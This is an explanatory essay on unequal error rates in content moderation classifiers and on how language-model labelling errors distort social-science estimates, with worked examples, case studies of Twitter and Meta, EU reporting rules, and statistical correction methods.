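Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the classifier never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of scoring, including human moderation.

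### What the conflict does not excuse

Neither proof shows that a platform must equalise precision. A classifier that distinguishes violating posts from others equally well in both groups will have equal error rates at a single threshold, and its precision will be higher for the group with the higher violation rate. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be the best choice in at least some settings, and using separate thresholds for each group is one way to do it.

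The conflict also shrinks as classifiers improve. If precision were 95% and the classifier missed 5% of hateful posts, the false positive rates in the example would be 0.6% and 2.1%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of 6.3. A company that attributes a large gap to different base rates should be able to show that the formula predicts a gap of that size.

In tests where every group has the same share of hateful posts, such as the one by Debevc and colleagues, the gaps between groups come from the classifier, the texts or the labels, not from different base rates.

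The measured base rate depends on how posts are labelled. Chouldechova warns that records of reoffending include only the people the police caught. On a platform, annotators decide which posts count as hateful. Suppose they mislabelled 200 of group B's 1,000 posts as hateful when they were harmless, so that the group's true base rate is 10% rather than 30%. Measured against those labels, a classifier trained on them would still have a false positive rate of 8.6% (60 of 700 posts). If it also flags 80% of the mislabelled posts, it actually flags 220 of the group's 900 harmless posts, or 24%.

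### Unequal removals and unequal errors

Most public arguments about biased moderation start from counts of removals or suspensions, which mix two things:

share removed = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate

A group can lose more posts because its members break the rules more often or because the platform makes more mistakes about them.

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues confirmed that Twitter suspended them more often and asked whether this showed bias. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a press release from one of the universities involved, the researchers sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October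 2020. Half of the sample had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The researchers had also recorded which news sites each user linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and a politically balanced group of laypeople rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It also shared far more of them when only Republicans' ratings counted.

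A rule against spreading low-quality news would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters even if Twitter had enforced it without political bias. But the suspension figures don't show that Twitter did so, because very different error rates could produce them. The table gives two invented explanations that fit the figures equally well:

| | Biden group | Trump group, if errors are equal | Trump group, if rule-breaking is equal |
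|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that broke the rules | 4.4% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Rule-breakers whom Twitter missed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rule-abiding accounts that Twitter suspended | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| All accounts suspended | 4.5% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

The data on news links show that the two groups behaved differently, so the last column is unlikely to be the full explanation, though a mixture of explanations is still possible. Estimating the error rates would require checking whether individual suspensions were correct, and nobody did that.

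*Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these particular users. Mosleh and colleagues measured links to untrustworthy sites, but Twitter may have suspended the users for other reasons. They also found that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, which may account for some of the suspensions.

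Reason also points out that "misinformation" is a contested category that can serve as a cover for bias against opinions. The ratings by Republicans answer that concern well for news sites, but they don't address which rules a platform chooses to have. The choice of period matters too. Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, and Reason suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Mosleh and colleagues accept that the pattern may change with time and that people who share news online aren't representative of the public, but they found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

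Later work replaced the ratings of news sites with judgements of individual posts. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, a program in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to posts. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that met this condition between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from X, so the imbalance doesn't come from Republicans posting more.

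Volunteers' notes on Republicans' posts passed 10.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts. This is evidence against the possibility that Democratic volunteers targeted Republicans, since one would then expect many weak notes that failed to win agreement. One weakness is that the data omit misleading posts that no volunteer chose to write about.

Republicans wrote 82% of the noted posts about health, 73% of those about politics and 64% of those about the economy. Someone who saw only the number of sanctions on each issue might conclude that moderators were most biased on health, but the difference could come from what people posted.

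Similar complaints can also have different causes. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) recounts a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which conservative, Black and transgender users all reported frequent removals. The conservatives' removed posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and transgender users mostly described removed posts that followed the rules and were about their own experiences. If those accounts are accurate, the conservatives experienced unequal enforcement and the other two groups unequal error. The evidence for this distinction is weak because it relies on users' own descriptions of the posts.

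Accurate enforcement can still have unequal effects. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models a platform with two ideological groups, where moderators remove only toxic posts. Readers in both groups benefit from seeing less toxicity, but people in the minority write less, and the gap between the two groups' welfare grows as moderation becomes stricter. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this, so an objection to it is an objection to the rule or its side effects, not to the classifier.

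### Should political views have the same protection as ethnicity or religion?

Rules against hate speech usually protect people on the basis of ethnicity, religion or sexuality, but not party. Some authorities list political opinion alongside such traits. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to commission an outside review of how it handles incitement to violence against people of any nationality, ethnicity, religion or political opinion (Meta, 2025). The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds including ethnic origin and political opinion. The Charter doesn't bind private companies directly, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to the rights in it.

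One argument against equal protection is that a person's politics can be connected to the violation in a way that ethnicity is not. Even with an accurate classifier, a rule against false claims about vaccines will affect a movement that campaigns on those claims more than it affects the movement's opponents. Democratic debate also needs room for harsh criticism of parties and their supporters. A rule that treated "Republicans have wrecked this country" like an ethnic slur would suppress ordinary political speech.

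However, people can change their religious beliefs as well as their political ones, yet hate speech rules protect religion. Wrongly removing one side's posts also harms readers, who see a distorted debate. Political opinion also often overlaps with ethnicity. A post about Palestinian statehood may express both a political opinion and a national identity, so a platform that ignores errors related to political opinion could overlook ethnic discrimination.

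The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because "protection" can mean two things. Platforms can reasonably differ on whether insults to Republicans count as hate speech, which is about protecting people as targets. Protecting people as authors means that a Republican's harmless post is as likely to stay up as a Democrat's. This is difficult to argue against, since wrongly removing harmless posts doesn't serve any rule. It doesn't require equal numbers of removals or a belief that either party is a vulnerable group.

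This unfairness is harder to measure because an auditor would need to know each author's politics, which classifiers infer poorly for ordinary users. EU data protection law also treats political opinions, like ethnicity and religion, as sensitive information that companies generally may not process without a specific justification.

### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Every error rate depends on somebody's judgement of which posts should have come down. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) examined how much the choice of judge matters, using 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. When people judged the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39% and Black respondents 35%. Women did not rate the comments as more toxic than men did, so the groups differed partly in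 what they thought a platform should do about toxicity.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 people drawn from the respondents. For each comment, a random team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. Chen and Lee measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

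A team that mirrored the US population still didn't protect everyone equally. Gay, lesbian and bisexual users saw a smaller reduction than others until people like them made up more than about 40% of the team. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, in all four realistic teams the study simulated. When a majority of five moderators decided each case, Black respondents had to make up about 60% of the pool to be protected as well as white respondents.

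This happens because a proportional team mostly applies the majority's standard, and deciding by majority vote makes the team apply it more consistently. The comments that Black respondents found most toxic were often not ones that others would remove.

The simulation has limits. The respondents were paid online workers who judged comments without following any platform's rules. "Protection" in the simulation means that a group sees less of what it finds toxic, whether or not the comments attack that group. The study also leaves out the harm to commenters, which would rise if a platform adopted the standard of whichever group wanted the most removals.

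The main dispute is over those costs. People who belong to a target group may recognise a coded insult that others miss, so there is good reason to give their judgement extra weight on such posts. But on contested political speech, each side tends to see itself as the target. If a platform let only Israelis decide what counts as incitement against Israelis, and only Palestinians decide what counts as incitement against Palestinians, it would probably remove many posts that the other side considers legitimate. Written rules help, but people still have to interpret them, and annotators disagree most about the posts that matter most here.

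### Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew

Violence between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021 led to complaints that Facebook and Instagram were silencing Palestinians. At the Oversight Board's request, Meta commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language, and missed more violations in Hebrew. Its systems also proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them.

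Meta was more likely to remove Palestinians' harmless posts and less likely to catch incitement against them in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A missing classifier can't wrongly remove posts, but abuse in that language stays up until a user reports it or another system finds it. BSR found that Meta had also missed Arabic posts inciting violence against Israelis and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

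Other likely causes were human or legal. Meta's rules incorporate US restrictions on designated terrorist organisations. Some Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and the classifier may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. A contractor copying terms from a US Treasury list added #AlAqsa to a hashtag blocklist, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results. According to Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, BSR found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias.

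The errors also had lasting effects. Meta gives accounts "strikes" for violations, and these can make an account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. A user who didn't appeal a wrongful removal kept the strike, so two groups with the same false positive rate could suffer different amounts of harm if one appealed less often.

BSR did not publish error rates. It explained that nobody knew how common violating posts were in Israel and Palestine, so there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed. A false positive rate would divide wrongful removals by the number of harmless posts, whereas the per-user comparison divides them by the number of users. If Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict than Hebrew speakers, they would have had more wrongful removals per user even if moderation was equally accurate in both languages. The missing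 classifier and the cases BSR read are stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the per-user comparison.

Meta says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. But it decided not to measure the prevalence of hate against each protected group, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources. Without that measurement, Meta can't easily tell whether it protects some groups less than others.

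### Why Meta's "13% fewer mistakes" cannot settle the question

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to find and remove serious violations such as scams and illegal content (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models and that Meta would cut back on moderators from outside companies. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the *Financial Times*, language models had already taken over about half of human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

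In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change was causing serious errors. Dupré (2026) summarises their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some moderation teams had lost half their staff and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

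Another summary of the same report, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. These figures can't show that errors increased, because the group doesn't see every takedown and some of the ones it recorded may have been correct. More people may also have known to report takedowns to the group.

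Meta replied that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation were baseless. It said its latest tests showed that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. Even if both figures are exact, the average could conceal a decline in one language. Here is an invented example:

| | Decisions | Errors by human reviewers | Errors by the AI system |
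|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 (13% fewer) |

The AI system makes 13% fewer errors overall but 50% more in Arabic, so the employees' complaint about languages other than English and Meta's reply could both be true. A system could also reduce errors on posts about taxation while increasing them on posts about abortion, or reduce them in one dialect of Arabic while increasing them in another.

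The average also doesn't show how the errors divide between authors and targets. A system that finds more violations protects targets better, but it could also wrongly remove more posts, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total. Total errors also depend on the number of decisions. If the system makes 13% fewer errors per decision but twice as many decisions, it makes 74% more errors in total.

Measured error rates also depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which cover only people who appealed. If Meta's test also treated reviewers' decisions as the correct labels, a model that repeated the reviewers' shared biases would be scored as accurate.

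Errors by a single model can also be harder to avoid than errors by people. Human reviewers disagree, so one may allow a phrase that another wrongly removes, whereas a model that misreads the phrase may remove it everywhere.

None of this shows that the human reviewers were fairer, and BSR's findings suggest that they often weren't. Tonneau and colleagues studied how classifiers and human reviewers could work together. Their classifiers were poor at deciding whether a tweet was hateful but good at ranking tweets, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a simulation where moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, the staff numbers that Twitter had reported were enough to prevent only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. English, French and German speakers gained meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers gained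 almost none.

The gap between languages came partly from the classifiers and partly from how many moderators the company assigned to each language. German reached a high level of protection with about 1,000 moderators, and Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Cutting reviewers can therefore change how unequal protection is, even if the classifier stays the same.

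### What European law requires platforms to report

The Digital Services Act is the main law that makes platforms publish information about automated moderation errors. Article 15 requires all but small companies to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. They must also publish how many posts they restricted for each type of violation and how often they reversed a decision after a complaint.

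Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, and Article 42 requires them to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. The Act doesn't require a breakdown by topic, dialect, target group or the author's politics. A report could therefore show that a classifier is less accurate in Polish than in German, but not that it is less accurate on abortion than on taxation within either language. The counts for each type of violation don't show this either, because posts on any political issue can break the same rule, such as a ban on hate speech.

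The language breakdown covers only the official languages of member states, so it leaves out Arabic and Hebrew, the languages in the best-documented case of uneven moderation. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, but a platform can comply with Article 42 without reporting how often its systems misjudge Arabic posts.

Even for the languages it covers, the Act's text doesn't prescribe how to calculate an error rate, so a company could base it on successful appeals. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 authors appeal, and it restores 50 posts. It could report a 5% error rate without knowing how many of the 900 unappealed removals were wrong. If half were, the true rate would be 50%. Neither figure includes abuse that the classifier missed, so an error rate based on appeals can't show whether the platform protects some targets less than others.

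## What do uneven errors do to research findings?

An error rate that isn't broken down by topic misleads researchers as well as regulators. Researchers count the labels a classifier assigns and compare the counts between issues, parties or years. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one issue than on another, the counts can differ even when the same number of posts on each issue fit the label.

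### How uneven errors invent a difference

The share of posts that a classifier puts into a category follows the same formula as the share that a platform removes:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Suppose 20% of posts are hateful on both immigration and taxation. The classifier finds more of the hate about immigration but also raises more false alarms there:

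| | Immigration | Taxation |
|---|---|---|
| True share of hateful posts | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Hateful posts found, as a share of all posts | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless posts flagged, as a share of all posts | 4% | 1.6% |
| Observed share | 22% | 13.6% |

A researcher who trusted the labels would report that hate is 1.6 times as common in posts about immigration. With 1,000 posts on each issue, the difference would easily pass a significance test. Collecting more posts would narrow the error bars but would not correct the estimates.

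Uneven errors can also hide a real difference. If only 10% of the immigration posts were hateful, the classifier would label 13.5% of them hateful, almost the same share as for taxation, even though hate would be twice as common in the taxation posts.

Trends can mislead even if the error rates never change. The observed change in the share of hate equals the true change multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is 0.85 on immigration and 0.58 on taxation. If the true share rose by 10 points on both issues, the observed share would rise by 8.5 points on immigration and 5.8 on taxation.

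Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared toxicity across ten issues in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*. They used a moderation model from OpenAI to find toxic posts among 726,566 posts on X from the weeks around the 2024 US election, and small language models to label each post's issue and ideology. They found that toxicity was most intense on identity-related issues. That conclusion depends on the moderation model making similar errors on all ten issues, and posts about identity probably name more of the groups whose names can raise toxicity scores. In the earlier audit of five commercial services, OpenAI's was the least sensitive to such names, but the audit tested it in 2024 and OpenAI has changed its model since.

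Cao and colleagues also found more toxicity in partisan posts than in neutral ones. The same feature of a post could affect both labels. If angry wording makes one model more likely to label a post toxic and another more likely to label it partisan, the two labels will occur together more often than toxicity and partisanship really do.

### Recovering the true share

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

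true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.20 for immigration and (0.136 − 0.02) ÷ (0.6 − 0.02) = 0.20 for taxation, so the difference between the uncorrected rates came from the classifier's errors.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each issue. A researcher who had measured only the average rates, 0.75 for recall and 0.035 for false positives, would get 26% for immigration and 14% for taxation. The false gap would grow from 8 points to almost 12.

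The estimates of the error rates must also be precise, which takes many labelled posts in each slice. If the recall of 0.6 on taxation was estimated from 50 hateful posts, the true recall could plausibly be from 0.46 to 0.74. The corrected share could then be from 16% to 26%, even if the false positive rate were known exactly.

Finally, the error rates must come from posts like the ones in the study. Rates from 2022 may not apply to posts from 2026. To correct a comparison of Republicans' and Democrats' posts about immigration, a researcher needs error rates for each party's posts on that issue.

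### A right total from wrong labels

Real language models make errors large enough to change a study's findings. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters on collections of tweets that already had gold labels. One collection contained 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it, 16.4% supported it and the rest took neither side. Kotte gave each model four versions of the instructions. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each model labelled as opposed:

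| Instructions | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Stressing safety and fairness | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Describing the model as a labelling function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Asking for reasoning before the label | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Every estimate is 14 to 43 points too low, and the models labeled too many tweets neutral. With 280 tweets, chance can't explain errors this large. Changing only the instructions moved Mistral's estimate by almost 17 points, and no version of the instructions worked best for all three models.

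The models' errors on hate speech differed. In a sample of 500 tweets, 43% were hateful. With the plain instructions, Mistral's estimate was 75.2%, Qwen2.5's was 70.6%, and Zephyr's was exactly 43.0%.

Zephyr's total count of hateful tweets was right only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 hateful tweets (31.6% of them) and wrongly flagged 68 harmless ones (23.9%). A researcher who checked only the total would have concluded that the model was reliable.

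That cancellation depends on the base rate. Missed posts and false alarms balance only when:

true share = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + false negative rate)

For Zephyr this is 0.239 ÷ (0.239 + 0.316) = 0.43. If the same error rates applied to an issue where 10% of posts were hateful, Zephyr would label 28% of posts hateful. An accurate total on one issue is therefore weak evidence of an accurate total on another, even if the classifier's error rates are the same on both.

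Kotte notes that larger models may behave differently. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025), which asked models whether passages expressed solidarity with migrants, the opposite ("anti-solidarity"), a mixture or neither. GPT-5 had the highest scores and matched the other annotators' consensus about as well as a single human annotator did on average. Yet it still chose "neither" too often and recognised only 27% of the mixed passages, compared with 42% for human annotators. When its labels were used to estimate each category's share in each decade, the typical error was 7 percentage points.

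GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled too many news articles "centre" in the test by Kennedy and colleagues. Stronger models therefore seem to drift toward neutral labels too, though less strongly. However, the tasks were different, and these models could give different results on Kotte's abortion test.

### How the choice of model changes a conclusion

Researchers choose a model and write its instructions, often without a strong reason to prefer one option over another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one is statistically significant.

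One study used 18 models to repeat 37 human-labelled tasks from social science, with five to seven versions of the instructions for each task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. It ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

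The table gives results for four models. The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall figure weights both kinds equally.

| Model | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
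| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31% | 44% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |

Labels from the best models produced false differences at about five times the 5% rate that such a test is supposed to allow. Random labels led to the wrong conclusion 53% of the time, and the smallest model did little better. Cao and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to label ideology, though its accuracy on their task may differ from its average here.

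These figures partly reflect the use of a strict cutoff. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the comparison counts as an error even though the two results are nearly the same. False differences were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%, but errors were also common where the human labels gave a clear answer. The test may have been easier than real research, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed.

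Even accurate labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. F1 doesn't measure whether errors are spread evenly between the groups a researcher compares, and a few errors concentrated in one group can create or erase a small difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models.

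Dishonest researchers can produce false findings even more often by choosing the model and instructions that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and instructions before they see the results, and report every combination they tried.

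### When the company changes the classifier

A researcher who uses a commercial service may not know which version of the classifier produced the labels. Of the 241 papers on Perspective API that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 50 used it to measure online discussion, another 61 to score the output of language models, and 29 to filter the text that such models learn from. Perspective's errors become part of these papers' findings.

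Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to harmless and 232 the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49% even though the text was identical. A study that scored each year's posts as they appeared could have reported a fall in toxicity caused entirely by such an update.

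Perspective's scores can also be a poor measure of political incivility. Gervais and colleagues compared them with human labels of tweets by members of Congress and found an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier with a precision and recall of one-third each would get that score. Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in concepts, since a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite language. The F1 would also be lower if incivility were rare in the tweets.

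Other flaws affect comparisons between issues or languages. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed abuse at the end of long posts, and more often on issues that attract long posts. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97, which would make a comparison of Hindi and English forums unreliable.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score new texts or repeat an old study from scratch. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers who kept their texts and the scores can still correct their findings, because the correction method needs human labels for a sample of the texts but no further access to the classifier.

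### Correcting a count with hand-labelled posts

The method described earlier for correcting a language model's estimate of accuracy also works for counts, without separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. The researcher adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in a random sample:

corrected share = classifier's share among all posts + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

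Each label is 1 if the post is in the category and 0 if not. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the classifier from the first example flags 13.6% of 10,000 posts about taxation as hateful. People then label a random 500 of the posts. In a typical sample, they find 100 hateful posts, while the classifier flagged 68 because it missed 40 and wrongly flagged 8. The average difference is 32 ÷ 500, or 6.4 percentage points, and adding it to 13.6% gives a corrected share of 20%.

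The 500 hand-labelled posts would give a correct estimate on their own, but adding the classifier reduces the margin of error from 3.4 points to 2.6. Getting the same margin with hand labels alone would take about 840 labelled posts.

For rare categories, adding a classifier can make the estimate worse than using hand labels alone. Hand labels vary little when nearly all posts are harmless, so the classifier has to be very accurate to improve the estimate. If 2% of posts are hateful, the simple correction helps only if the classifier mislabels fewer than about 2% of posts. Researchers can avoid this by giving the classifier's labels a smaller weight, which they estimate from the sample.

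Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for social science, uses a more flexible version. It trains a small statistical model to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other information, such as the date. It then gives every post an adjusted value:

- For a post that nobody checked, the value is the predicted label.
- For a post that people checked, the value is the predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ the probability of choosing that post for checking.

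The researcher then averages these values as if they were ordinary labels. In the taxation example, each post has a 5% chance of being checked, so each checked post represents 20 posts. If the prediction is the classifier's own label, a checked hateful post that the classifier missed gets a value of 0 + 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, and a checked harmless post that it flagged gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.05 = −19. These values are meaningless for a single post, but their average over the 10,000 posts is 20%.

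Dividing by the probability also lets a researcher check a larger share of the posts from a rare group or an early decade, because each of those posts then counts for less.

#### What the correction requires

Every post must have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Labelling the posts that are easiest to find breaks this rule, and so does discarding posts that annotators find too ambiguous.

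The correction must also allow the error to differ between the groups being compared. In the example, the classifier's share is 2 points too high on immigration and 6.4 points too low on taxation. A researcher who calculated one average correction for both issues would add 2.2 points to each, leaving the false 8.4-point gap unchanged.

The corrected shares can be only as accurate as the human labels. If annotators apply a stricter standard to one issue, the shares will reflect that difference.

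Baumann and colleagues tested two such corrections, and both reduced false differences to close to the level found with hand labels alone. But they missed real differences much more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is largely because accurate error bars are too wide to detect a small effect when the correction is based on only 100 hand-labelled texts.

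Using 1,000 hand labels and no model led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used a model. This result probably understates the value of models in large studies, where researchers can hand-label only a small share of the texts. Some of the datasets were so small that 1,000 texts made up as much as 70% of them, so the sample contained most of the data that defined the right answer.

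### An example from the German parliament

Kostikova and colleagues applied design-based supervised learning to about 63,000 passages on migrants from German parliamentary debates between 1867 and 2025. Trained students had labelled 2,184 of the passages, sampled by decade so that every period was represented. Three open models labelled all the passages, and the researchers used the share of models that chose each label.

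To test the correction, they pretended to have only a fifth of the human labels. They corrected the models' estimates with that fifth, compared the results with the full set of human labels, and repeated this 300 times with different samples. The table shows the typical error in each category's share per decade:

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Four main categories | 7.7 points | 4.2 points |
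| Detailed types of solidarity and anti-solidarity | 8.6 points | 4.0 points |
| "Neither" category only | 12.4 points | 4.4 points |
| "Mixed" category only | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |

The correction made the estimated share of mixed passages slightly worse, because the models had already estimated it well and the small sample added noise.

The correction changed one finding about the kind of solidarity that politicians expressed. Based on the models' labels, speakers seemed to appeal mostly to a shared sense of belonging. The human labels and the corrected estimates both showed that they more often appealed to compassion for people in need.

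The models' errors also differed by party. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 attributed too much anti-solidarity to speakers from the Greens and the Left, mostly because they mistook criticism of anti-migrant views for the views themselves. The same confusion of use and mention leads classifiers to flag replies to hate speech. Uncorrected labels would have made the parties look more alike than they were. The correction greatly reduced these errors, and removing the two models barely changed the corrected estimates of anti-solidarity by party.

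The study's main historical finding is that anti-solidarity has exceeded solidarity since 2019, for the first time since the war. The human labels alone show this. The researchers also read the models' anti-solidarity labels on hand-labelled passages from 2015 onward and judged at most 11.3% to be clear errors, too few to close the gap.

The yearly figures for individual parties are less certain. Of the 19,759 passages from 2009 to 2025 with a known party, 543 had human labels, or about six per party per year, so these estimates rely heavily on the models and on patterns from other years. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.62 on the main categories and 0.37 to 0.42 on the detailed types.

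### What agreement between models rules out

A cheaper check is to repeat the analysis with other models. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied 408,464 episodes of American television news from 2013 to 2025. GPT-4o rated the partisanship of about 86,000 transcript segments from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), and a smaller network, trained to rate segments the same way, rated the other 3.4 million. Fox News was more partisan than MSNBC and CNN on every topic. It also supported Republican views more often than it attacked Democratic ones, whereas MSNBC and CNN attacked more than they supported.

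GPT-4o may lean left, so the researchers repeated the main analyses on a random subset with four other models: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. The models differed in how far left or right they placed the same segments, but all the main findings held. A leaning or quirk of GPT-4o alone is therefore unlikely to explain the findings.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out errors they share, and they share many. In the German study, when two models were both wrong about a passage, they gave the same wrong label 45% to 49% of the time. In two-thirds of the cases where a vote among the three models produced the wrong result, all three were wrong. All three of Kotte's models also underestimated opposition to abortion, so a researcher who took their agreement as confirmation would have trusted a wrong estimate.

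Figures from Dutta and colleagues help show which findings could be affected. On 250 segments that people had also labelled, GPT-4o found 75% of those negative about Democratic views but only 61% of those negative about Republican views. It found 79% of those supporting Republican views and 62% of those supporting Democratic views. The differences could be partly due to chance, because only some of the 250 segments contained each feature.

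The observed share equals the true share × recall ÷ precision. Suppose Fox News attacked Democratic views in 60% of its segments and MSNBC attacked Republican views in 60% of its own. With GPT-4o's published precision and recall, the observed shares would be about 51% for Fox News and 44% for MSNBC, a difference of about 7 points. The study reports 62% and 53%, so by this rough calculation, uneven errors could account for most of that 9-point difference.

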